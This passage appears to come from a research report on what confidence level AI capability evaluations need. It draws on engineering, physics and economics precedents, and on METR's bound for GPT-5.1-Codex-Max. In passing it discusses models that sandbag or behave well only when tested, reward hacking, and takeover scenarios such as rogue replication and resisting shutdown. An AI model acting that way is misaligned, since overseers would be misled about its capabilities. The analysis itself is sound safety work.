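None of the study's measurements concerned AI, so it can't provide a value of ν for capability evaluations. Evaluators could estimate ν by the same method if several teams independently measured the same models and published their estimates and uncertainties. JCGM recommends such comparisons, between methods and between laboratories, for finding unrecognised systematic effects, but they would still miss errors that all the teams shared. Because z ignores the direction of a disagreement, evaluators would also need to check separately whether the teams tended to underestimate capability, which is the dangerous direction.

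### The chance that the analysis is wrong

JCGM considers the uncertainty due to the measurement method perhaps the hardest component to evaluate. Other methods, including some not yet invented, might give systematically different results that seem just as valid. There is no sample of such methods from which to calculate a standard deviation.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the same problem in terms of probability. A calculated risk is only the risk given that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event of concern and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

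P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

In one illustration, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

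For a capability threshold, X is the event that the model is above the threshold. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong, and that if it is wrong, there is a 10% chance that the model is above the threshold. If the analysis is right, assume the errors are normally distributed. The total risk at the acceptance limit is then as follows.

| k | Risk if the analysis is sound | Total risk |
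|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.23% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.103% |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 0.1% |

The second term contributes 1% × 10% = 0.1% at any k. An evaluator with these beliefs could never justify passing a model if a false acceptance were more than 999 times as bad as a false rejection. Raising k from 2 to 3 still removes most of the risk, but raising it beyond 4 removes almost none, even though the risk given a sound analysis keeps falling.

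A 1% chance of a serious error isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription.

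Good physicists can make large prediction errors even when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

An analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State estimated that the collider had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of creating a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the stated risk. The analysis was in fact flawed, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, when observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Tegmark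 and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. On a normal distribution, that corresponds to k ≈ 13. The figure may well be correct given the physics behind it, but we can infer very little from it about the chance that the physics is incomplete.

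### What the floor depends on

The 10% in the example is the probability the evaluator would assign without the test, based on whatever else they know about the model. For a small model far behind the frontier, it might be 1 in 10,000, and the floor would be one in a million. For a new model that the trend in capabilities places right at the threshold, it might be 50%. The floor would then be 0.5%, and the evaluator couldn't justify a pass for any cost ratio above 199. So the same test, with the same chance of a flaw, supports much less confidence as models approach the threshold.

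A fixed floor also assumes that the result of a flawed test is worthless. Often it will still carry some information. Suppose instead that, with 1% probability, the true standard uncertainty is ten times the stated one. The risk at the acceptance limit is then

0.99 × Φ(−k) + 0.01 × Φ(−k/10),

which falls to 0.1% at k ≈ 12.8. A large enough margin does work in this case, and the calculation amounts to another heavy-tailed distribution. Whether a flaw creates a heavy tail or a floor depends on its nature. A few faulty tasks add error of limited size, while a model that deliberately underperforms when tested could produce a low reading whatever its true capability.

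Independent arguments lower the floor. The safety analysis for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider has three layers. Any black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should also keep their electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If both conclusions were wrong, the survival of dense stars would still rule out a dangerous rate of growth. An evaluator could similarly use two separate tests. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, there is a 0.01% chance that both are flawed, and the floor falls from 0.1% to 0.001%. But if 0.2 percentage points of each test's 1% come from a flaw that would affect both, the floor is about 0.02%, nearly all of it due to the shared flaw.

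Ord and colleagues accept the objection that an unsound argument might have overstated the risk as easily as understated it, but only for moderate probabilities. When the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the overall estimate. Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They reply that there is no plausible mechanism by which a dropped pencil could destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems equally likely to do so. That reply is harder to use for an AI model that is being evaluated because people have described how it could cause a catastrophe. In that case, the loss from a false rejection, which the expected-loss rule already includes, keeps the evaluator from forbidding everything.

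### Weitzman's dismal theorem

If the loss from a false acceptance is fixed and there is no floor, the expected-loss rule gives a finite coverage factor k however heavy the tail is. A finite k is no longer guaranteed if the harm keeps growing as a model's true capability rises further above the threshold.

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) analyses a problem of this form. In its model, the effect of warming on the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, but people have to infer the standard deviation from a finite number of observations. Averaging over the possible standard deviations gives a t-distribution, whose tail falls as a power of the size of the disaster. The value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with that size, because people need it more when they have less. This value eventually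 grows faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. More observations raise the degrees of freedom, but the expected value remains infinite for any finite number of them.

To get finite answers in his dismal theorem, Weitzman sets a floor under consumption that depends on the value people place on avoiding the end of civilisation. As that value grows without limit, so does the expected value.

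The same could be true of the harm from a dangerous model. In the earlier example, harm started at 1,000 times the loss from a false rejection and grew tenfold with each further standard uncertainty. The best k was 3.3 with normal errors. With a t-distribution, whatever its degrees of freedom, the expected harm is infinite, so no reading is low enough for the model to pass.

Harm can't grow forever, since there are only so many people to hurt. Capping it makes the answer finite, but the cap then determines the answer. The table uses 4 degrees of freedom for the heavy tail.

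| Greatest possible harm, relative to a false rejection | Best k, normal | Best k, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.3 | 39 |
| 1 billion | 3.3 | about 230 |

If errors are normally distributed, the evaluator can choose the coverage factor k without knowing how bad the worst case is. A heavy tail makes that choice depend almost entirely on the worst case, which nobody has observed.

### Nordhaus's reply

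William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, accepts the mathematics but disputes how often it applies. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) examines these conditions in more detail.

One condition is that the loss becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic. A society with such preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of an impact, even 1 in 10²⁰. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them is extremely expensive.

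The theorem also requires a tail that is heavy enough relative to how fast harm grows. In a simplified version of the model, Nordhaus assumes that large falls in consumption follow a power law, as the tail of a t-distribution does. He estimates an exponent of about 4 from falls in national output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, or 2.4 for the very worst falls. With an exponent of 3, the theorem would hold only if people's aversion to risk were about twice the value Weitzman uses. In a threshold decision, if harm grows as a power m of the distance above the threshold, expected harm is finite as long as m is less than the degrees of freedom, ν. For example, if harm grows as the square of that distance, expected harm is finite with 4 degrees of freedom and infinite with 2.

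Finally, outside knowledge may put an upper limit on the uncertain quantity. Nordhaus uses 400,000 years of ice-core data to derive a limit of about 12 °C for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which rules out the infinite result. An evaluator might similarly argue that a model that fails at elementary programming can't carry out a sophisticated cyberattack. Such a limit cuts off the tail far more effectively than a larger k, though the argument for it can be wrong.

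Weitzman had already answered that ceilings and caps don't remove the problem, because they replace the infinity with a large number that depends on poorly understood limits. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, adds that the standard economic models are just as sensitive to choices that nobody can check. They estimate the damage from severe warming by extending a curve fitted to mild warming, and other curves that fit equally well imply much stricter policies.

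Nordhaus's 2010 paper also suggests a practical test for choosing a confidence level, which is to recalculate the decision while including rarer and rarer events and see whether it stops changing. Suppose planners move buildings 100 metres from a fault to allow for the worst earthquake in a century. If allowing for the worst in 1,000 or 10,000 years barely changes that distance, they can ignore the rest of the tail. If the distance keeps growing, the decision depends on the tail. In the example above, k settles at 3.3 under normal errors but rises from 39 to 230 under the heavy tail as the evaluator includes worse outcomes. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, finds no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies, so each case needs a check of this kind.

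Nordhaus also points out that a tail can dominate expected losses without affecting which policy is best. If no available policy could stop the largest asteroids, they are irrelevant to the choice between policies. Likewise, any danger that would remain after an evaluator rejected a model is irrelevant to whether the evaluator should reject it.

Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about how to combine studies, which matters whenever several teams evaluate the same AI model. Weitzman averaged the probability distributions from 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Nordhaus objected that combining studies with independent errors should narrow the uncertainty. Weitzman replied that most climate scientists regard the studies as rival models rather than repeated observations from one correct model.

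Suppose two evaluations of an AI model give 40 and 60 units, each with u = 10. If their errors are independent and normal, the combined estimate is 50 with u ≈ 7.1, and the 99.9% upper bound is 72. If instead only one of the two methods is right and we can't tell which, the bound is 89. With a threshold of 80, the model passes under the first assumption, which is Nordhaus's view of the evidence, but fails under the second, which is Weitzman's.

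## What levels do fields with catastrophic failures require, and how do they support them?

Nuclear, structural and aircraft engineers have set limits on the probability of disaster for decades, although they too know little about the tails of their distributions. Particle physicists are similarly strict before announcing a discovery. The table gives the usual level in each field and the one-sided coverage factor k that would match it under a normal distribution.

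| Field | Usual level | What it is a probability of | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety analysis | 5%, with 95% confidence | Exceeding a safety limit once a cooling accident has begun | 1.6 |
| European building design | 1 in 14,000 over 50 years | Structural failure of an ordinary building | 3.8 |
| Particle physics | 1 in 3.5 million | Background noise alone producing a signal this strong | 5.0 |
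| Civil aviation | 1 in a billion per flight hour | One particular kind of catastrophic failure | 6.0 |

The last column doesn't rank the fields by caution, because the probabilities refer to such different events.

### Nuclear safety: 95% of cases, with 95% confidence

Nuclear reactor operators must show by calculation that an emergency system would keep the fuel's metal cladding intact if the reactor lost its coolant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that US rules allow either a prescribed conservative model or a calculation that "realistically describes" the accident. A realistic calculation has to meet the safety limits with "high probability". *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* reports that the NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) proposes 95% as sufficient.

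Analysts simulate an accident many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random for each run, and use the worst result as an upper limit. In the "95/95" criterion, the first 95 is the percentage of possible outcomes that lie below the limit, and the second is the percentage confidence that the share is at least that large. The second figure is needed because the analysts have seen only a sample of outcomes.

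The number of runs comes from Wilks's formula, which the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced to the field in the early 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017). Let L be the value that 95% of all possible outcomes stay below. One run falls below L with probability 0.95, so all n runs do so with probability 0.95ⁿ. In that case even the worst run is too low to use as a limit. Otherwise at least one run reaches L, and the worst result covers at least 95% of outcomes. The analysts therefore need

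0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, or 59 runs.

The same calculation gives the number of runs for other levels.

| Share of outcomes covered | Confidence in that share | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 59 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 135 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |
| 99% | 99% | 459 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 6,905 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% slightly more than doubles the number of runs needed, while raising the share covered from 95% to 99.9% multiplies it by 50. A safety rule that specifies only "99.9%" could be referring to either the confidence or the share covered.

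Wilks's formula works for any shape of distribution, so it doesn't require guessing about the tails, as a coverage factor does. However, the limit it produces varies widely from one analysis to the next. Pál and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that repeating the analysis can easily give a higher limit. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) demonstrates this by using random numbers in place of a reactor simulation. For two sets of 59 runs, the chance that the second limit is higher is 50%. If the outcomes were normally distributed, the limit would fall between 1.65 and 3.1 standard deviations above the mean in 90% of repetitions. An operator could defeat the criterion by quietly repeating the analysis and submitting the lowest limit.

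Analysts can make the limit more stable by using the second-highest result of a larger sample, which takes 93 runs for 95/95. They also need 93 runs if two outputs have to stay within their limits at the same time.

The 5% chance of exceeding a limit applies only after a reactor has lost its coolant, which is already unlikely, so it is much less alarming than a 5% chance in every year of the reactor's life. If the accident frequency is 1 in 10,000 per year, for example, the frequency of accidents that exceed the limit would be 1 in 200,000 per year. Most of the protection comes from preventing the accident, and the 95/95 analysis covers one barrier among several.

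### Structures: a target for each consequence class

EN 1990, the European standard for the basis of structural design, sets stricter targets for structures whose collapse would do more harm. It states them as a reliability index β, the number of standard deviations between the expected safety margin and failure. If the margin is normally distributed, the probability of failure is Φ(−β), so β works like a one-sided k. The table shows the minimum β for a 50-year period in the 2002 edition.

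| Consequence class | Example | β | Probability of failure in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC1, low | Farm building | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 |
| CC2, medium | Homes and offices | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| CC3, high | Grandstand or concert hall | 4.3 | 1 in 117,000 |

Engineers support the targets with measured strengths of materials, records of wind and snow, and calculations that combine them, rather than by testing 117,000 grandstands for 50 years. To move a building from the middle class to the highest, they can design it for 10% greater loads and have an independent party check the design and construction.

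EN 1990 describes these probabilities as notional values for calibrating the code and comparing designs. They leave out gross human error, which strongly affects how often real structures fail. A capability threshold could also use consequence classes, requiring a higher level for helping to cause a pandemic than for helping with fraud. But the resulting number would be just as notional unless it accounted for mistakes in the evaluation.

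### Civil aviation: one failure in a billion flight hours

The aviation target comes from dividing an acceptable accident rate among the failures that could cause an accident. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. It assumes a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each may occur at most once in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

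Regulators call such a failure "extremely improbable". The European definition, as given by the aviation training firm Sassofia (2024), is that the failure is not expected to happen during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this level, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that many systems on each aircraft carry the same risk.

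Designers meet the target mainly through the aircraft's structure and equipment. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists techniques such as high-quality components and back-up systems, and says designers usually need two or more. Designers calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, which they can measure because parts fail fairly often.

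That calculation doesn't cover software faults. Littlewood and Strigini note that the 10⁻⁹ requirement excluded them, and certification relied on prescribed development practices instead. Aviation is the best-known example of an extreme target, but the target did not apply to software, the component that most resembles an AI model.

### Particle physics: five sigma

Particle physicists normally claim a discovery only if their data lie at least five standard deviations (5σ) above what background processes would produce. Under a normal distribution, background alone would produce an excess this large with probability 3 × 10⁻⁷. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) describes 5σ as a convention based on experience, not derived from first principles.

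Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, gives four traditional reasons for requiring 5σ. One is that many past signals of 3σ or 4σ vanished when more data arrived. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) describes a more recent case, in which two detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, recorded signals of 3.9σ and 3.4σ at the same mass that later disappeared.

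Another reason is the "look-elsewhere effect". The more places physicists search, the more likely they are to find a large fluctuation by chance. If they search 1,000 independent places, the chance of at least one 5σ fluctuation is about 0.03%, equivalent to 3.4σ in a single place.

Lyons also argues that a surprising claim needs stronger evidence, because it was less likely to be true before the experiment. Finally, physicists may have underestimated systematic errors. If those errors dominate and are twice the stated size, a reported 5σ result is only 2.5σ, and the chance of a false signal is about 20,000 times the stated one.

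Since these reasons apply more to some searches than to others, Lyons proposes different levels for different searches. These are some of his suggestions.

| Search | Surprising? | Many places searched? | Systematic errors? | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single top quarks | No | No | No | 3σ |
| Higgs boson | Medium | Yes, the mass was unknown | Medium | 5σ |
| Gravitational waves | No | Enormous number | Yes | 7σ |
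| Supersymmetric particles | Yes | Very large number | Yes | 7σ |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormously | No | Yes | Over 8σ |

Taken literally, 8σ is a probability below 1 in 10¹⁵, which no experiment could confirm. In practice, a level that high means physicists would sooner suspect an unknown fault than believe the result. Lyons prefers to deal with doubtful systematic errors directly. He passes on a suggestion from fellow physicist Bob Cousins to calculate how much larger the systematic errors would have to be to bring a result down to 5σ, and then judge whether errors of that size are plausible. An AI evaluator could similarly report how much a test would have to understate a model's capability for the model to be over the threshold.

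Surprise also matters at a capability threshold, because a low result for a new model is less credible when capabilities have been rising. Retesting a model until it passes is a form of the look-elsewhere effect.

But the five-sigma rule protects against announcing something that isn't there. Physicists customarily require only 95% confidence to exclude a particle from some range of masses. Claiming that a model is below a capability threshold resembles an exclusion. Physicists can accept the lower level because a wrong exclusion only delays a discovery, whereas wrongly accepting that a model is below the threshold may do irreversible harm. Five sigma is therefore a poor precedent for which confidence level to require, though Lyons's reasons for varying the level are useful.

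### The number of failure-free trials

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

This is Wilks's calculation again, with p as the share of outcomes left uncovered. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p takes about 3/p failure-free trials, which is about 3,000 trials for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and about 3 million for 1 in a million. At 99.9% confidence, the requirement rises to about 6.9/p. If one failure occurs, the requirement at 95% confidence rises to about 4.7/p.

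Anyone who claims a 0.1% risk after a few hundred trials is relying on something besides the trials, usually an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail.

At the failure rates aviation requires, waiting to observe a failure takes impractically long. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose probability of failure must not exceed 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. A single copy that just meets this target would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

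They also examine the shortcut of tracking how reliability improves as programmers fix bugs and then extrapolating. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Testing finds the easy bugs first, so each further improvement takes longer.

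Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from a Bayesian starting point. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that a system will run for a further time t without failing, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. A 95% chance of a failure-free year requires a record of 19 failure-free years, and a 99.9% chance requires 999. Stronger conclusions require strong prior beliefs, which need their own evidence. A good record for the development method adds little confidence. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, similar reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed in the next, or 92% after ten successes.

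Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their basic message still held. They explained that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence, and rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴. Faster computers had made far more simulated testing possible, so the main doubt had shifted to whether the test would detect a failure when one occurred.

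### Redundancy and its hidden assumption

Designers use redundancy to meet extreme reliability targets with parts of ordinary reliability. In Butler and Finelli's example, three versions of a program vote on each output, so the system fails only if at least two versions are wrong together. If each version is wrong once in a million executions and their errors are independent, the system fails about 3 times in 10¹² executions. At one execution per second, that is about once in 100 million hours.

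The calculation is worthless without independence, because the same three failure rates could then give a system failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour. Testers can't confirm independence by experiment either, because they would have to observe joint failures, which the calculation was meant to avoid. If joint failures happened once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none.

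There is good evidence that software versions fail together. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume independence for physical faults in hardware, where designers can separate the parts and their power supplies.

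Littlewood and Strigini explain that even independently written programs can fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two safeguards on an AI model each miss 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests on average. If every request were equally difficult, 1 in a million would get past both. If all the misses come from the hardest 1% of requests, where each safeguard fails 10% of the time, 1 in 10,000 would get past both. The joint risk is 100 times higher, even though neither safeguard influences the other.

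The strictest engineering targets nevertheless depend on such layers, operating history, and gradual changes to proven designs. None of the four fields meets its target by putting a very wide interval around a single test result. AI developers can also add layers, such as monitoring and access limits, to reduce the harm from a false acceptance. But they have less operating history because they may replace a frontier model within months.

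### Bayesian replies

Later researchers have tried to use prior evidence without overstating what they know. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a few beliefs, such as "I am 90% sure that the system meets its design goal". The assessor then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers, the classical formula requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than humans needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. Prior evidence can therefore cut the testing to a quarter, but 69 million miles is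 still a lot of driving. No amount of driving supports a claim stricter than the original design goal.

The result for software updates is especially relevant to AI models, which change often. Suppose the first version has driven the 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% about 170 million. Modest doubt about the new version can therefore cancel all the benefit of the first version's record.

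Doubts about the test have a stranger effect. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that if an assessor suspects that test results are positively correlated, a long run of successes can eventually reduce confidence. A simplified calculation shows why. Imagine three possibilities before testing:

- a 70% chance that the system is good and fails once in 100,000 trials
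- a 25% chance that it is bad and fails once in 10,000 trials
- a 5% chance that it is bad and the test never reveals its failures.

| Failure-free trials | Probability that the system is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 40,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 500,000 | 9% |

At first, the successes rule out the possibility that the system is bad and the test works. But even a good system should fail about five times in 500,000 trials, so a perfect record that long suggests that the test can't detect failures, and confidence in the system falls. If a good system could have no faults, confidence would not fall, but it would never rise above 0.70/0.75, or 93%.

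Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, emphasise that small departures from independence can matter a great deal. They also stress that being conservative about one question doesn't guarantee being conservative about another. The worst-case prior for an upper bound on the failure rate differs from the worst-case prior for future failure-free operation.

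In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find that logs that count a safety monitor's mistakes without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use the data cautiously. An AI evaluation that records only "task failed" has a similar gap, because it doesn't distinguish whether the model lacked the ability, refused, or had a broken tool.

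### What carries over to AI evaluation

AI evaluators can run many of their trials more quickly and cheaply than aircraft engineers can. They could feasibly test three million short prompts, but not three million attempts at a week-long task. But the formula n ≈ 3/p holds only if the trials are independent, represent real use, and reveal every failure.

Prompts are rarely independent. If an evaluator writes 100 prompts and makes 30 variants of each, and the variants of a prompt all succeed or fail together, the 3,000 trials provide only as much information as 100 independent trials. They support a bound of about 3% instead of 0.1%.

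Missed failures weaken the bound in proportion. If an automatic grader overlooks half of the harmful outputs, 3,000 apparently clean results support a bound of 0.2%. If the model recognises the test and behaves well only there, the results support no bound on its behaviour in use. More trials of the same kind wouldn't help, and in the example above they eventually lowered confidence.

The bound also has to account for how many attempts an attacker can make. If a model fails all 59 attempts at a dangerous task, we can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than 5% of the time. But at a 5% success rate, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. Even at a success rate of 1 in 1,000, that attacker would have a nearly 10% chance of at least one success.

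A developer could build an operating history through staged release, giving access to a few users first and widening it as the record grows. This limits exposure while evidence is scarce. It is suitable for failures that the developer can detect and survive, but not when the first failure could be the catastrophe.

### Forecasting rare model behaviours

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gets more information from each trial by estimating the query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces a harmful output. A query that produced a safe answer in one trial might produce a harmful one in 1 of every 10,000 attempts. A simple count of failures doesn't include that information.

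The method has three steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a small test set, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them against the logarithm of n, where a 1/n share of queries has a score at least that high.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Suppose the worst 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) and the worst 1 in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%, although no query in the test set came close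 to that probability.

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on Claude models, with queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Across all their combinations of sample sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

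A comparison method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. When forecasting how often queries with a high elicitation probability would occur, it was typically off by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000, compared with a factor of 6 or 7 for the method based on the highest scores. This is direct evidence from language models that a curve fitted to the middle of a distribution can fail badly in the tail.

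The forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, and they list uncertainty estimates as future work. Their largest extrapolation was about three orders of magnitude, while a widely used model may receive billions of queries. Extending the line to billions of queries repeats the step Butler and Finelli warned about, because no feasible test could show whether the line stays straight.

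The accuracy figures also limit the confidence level an evaluator could claim. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 14% missed by more than a factor of 10, as did 28% of forecasts across all the combinations. An evaluator who adds a tenfold margin therefore can't assume that the result is a 95% upper bound, let alone a 99.9% one. Some of those misses will be overestimates, which are safe, so the evaluator would need the distribution of underestimates to set the margin. The method is most useful as an early warning, because it can show that a behaviour absent from 1,000 queries is likely to appear in 100,000.

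## What confidence levels do AI evaluators, developers and regulators use now?

AI evaluators often publish 95% intervals but rarely say how confident they need to be before treating a model as below a dangerous capability level. The clearest exception is METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. METR assessed whether this model, or anything OpenAI might build from it in the next six months, could cause a catastrophe. It compared an upper bound on capability, set at the 97.5th percentile, with a level it considered too low to be dangerous. For a normal distribution, that percentile corresponds to a coverage factor of k = 1.96.

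### METR's upper bound for OpenAI's models

METR considered two developments that could lead to an AI takeover. In one, AI systems speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. In the other, which it calls rogue replication, AI systems acquire the resources they need to run without humans and resist being shut down. Either could happen inside a company before it releases a model, so METR needed to bound the capabilities of future models as well as measure those of the current one.

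On a suite of 170 tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The upper end is about 2.2 times the estimate and the lower end is the estimate divided by about 2.2, so the interval is symmetric on a logarithmic scale.

1. Resample the time horizon data many times, a method called bootstrapping. Each sample gives one plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models and one plausible time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
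2. In each sample, extend that time horizon into the future at that growth rate. Start the clock 60 days early, because OpenAI may have had an equally capable model in-house before the release.
3. For each future date, take the value that 97.5% of the samples stay below.

The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought that most other ways of extending the trend would also give a bound below 20 hours, and that a model with a 20-hour horizon would still be too weak for either development.

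It reached the 20-hour figure by judgement. A tenfold speed-up would probably require AI to do nearly all the engineering with little oversight, because in some areas people need more than a tenth of the original coding time to review and correct an AI's code. A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail half the time at tasks such as playing with a Flash video game and then rebuilding it. AI agents also tended to do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks, and some that could solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

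The 20-hour level is therefore a level METR considered safe, not the point where danger begins. The gap between the two is a second safety allowance of unknown size.

The 97.5% covers only part of the uncertainty. METR assumed the trend would continue, and said it couldn't rule out a break caused by a new algorithm or a very large increase in computing power. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI without verifying them, for example that OpenAI had not trained the model in a way that would encourage it to hide relevant information.

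Scoring choices also affected the estimate. When METR left out seven tasks it had found faulty, the estimated horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. When it counted "reward hacks", where a model passes by cheating, as successes, the horizon was 3 hours 50 minutes. If the bound for April rose in proportion, it would be about 17 hours in the first case and 19 in the second, or about 24 if both changes applied and their effects multiplied. METR had good reasons not to make either change in its main estimate. It had looked for faulty tasks only among failed runs, which biases the corrected figure upwards, and a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task. Still, the gap between 13 and 20 hours was not very large compared with these effects.

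A stricter percentile would have eliminated that margin. If the projection had a median of 6 hours and was normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the 99.9% bound would be about 21 hours. The chance of exceeding 20 hours would be about 0.17%, which is well below a 2.5% limit but above a 0.1% limit.

A possible break in the trend sets a minimum level of risk, as does the chance of a flawed analysis. If there were a 5% chance of a break and half of all breaks led to a horizon above 20 hours, the risk would be at least 2.5%, whichever percentile METR used.

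### How the bound held up

In February 2026, METR added estimates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex to its public list. Both were about six and a half hours, half the bound for April.

This comparison can only be rough. METR enlarged its task suite in January and corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements in March. The bound also applied to the models OpenAI had in-house in April, which would have reached the public later. In May, METR still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5.

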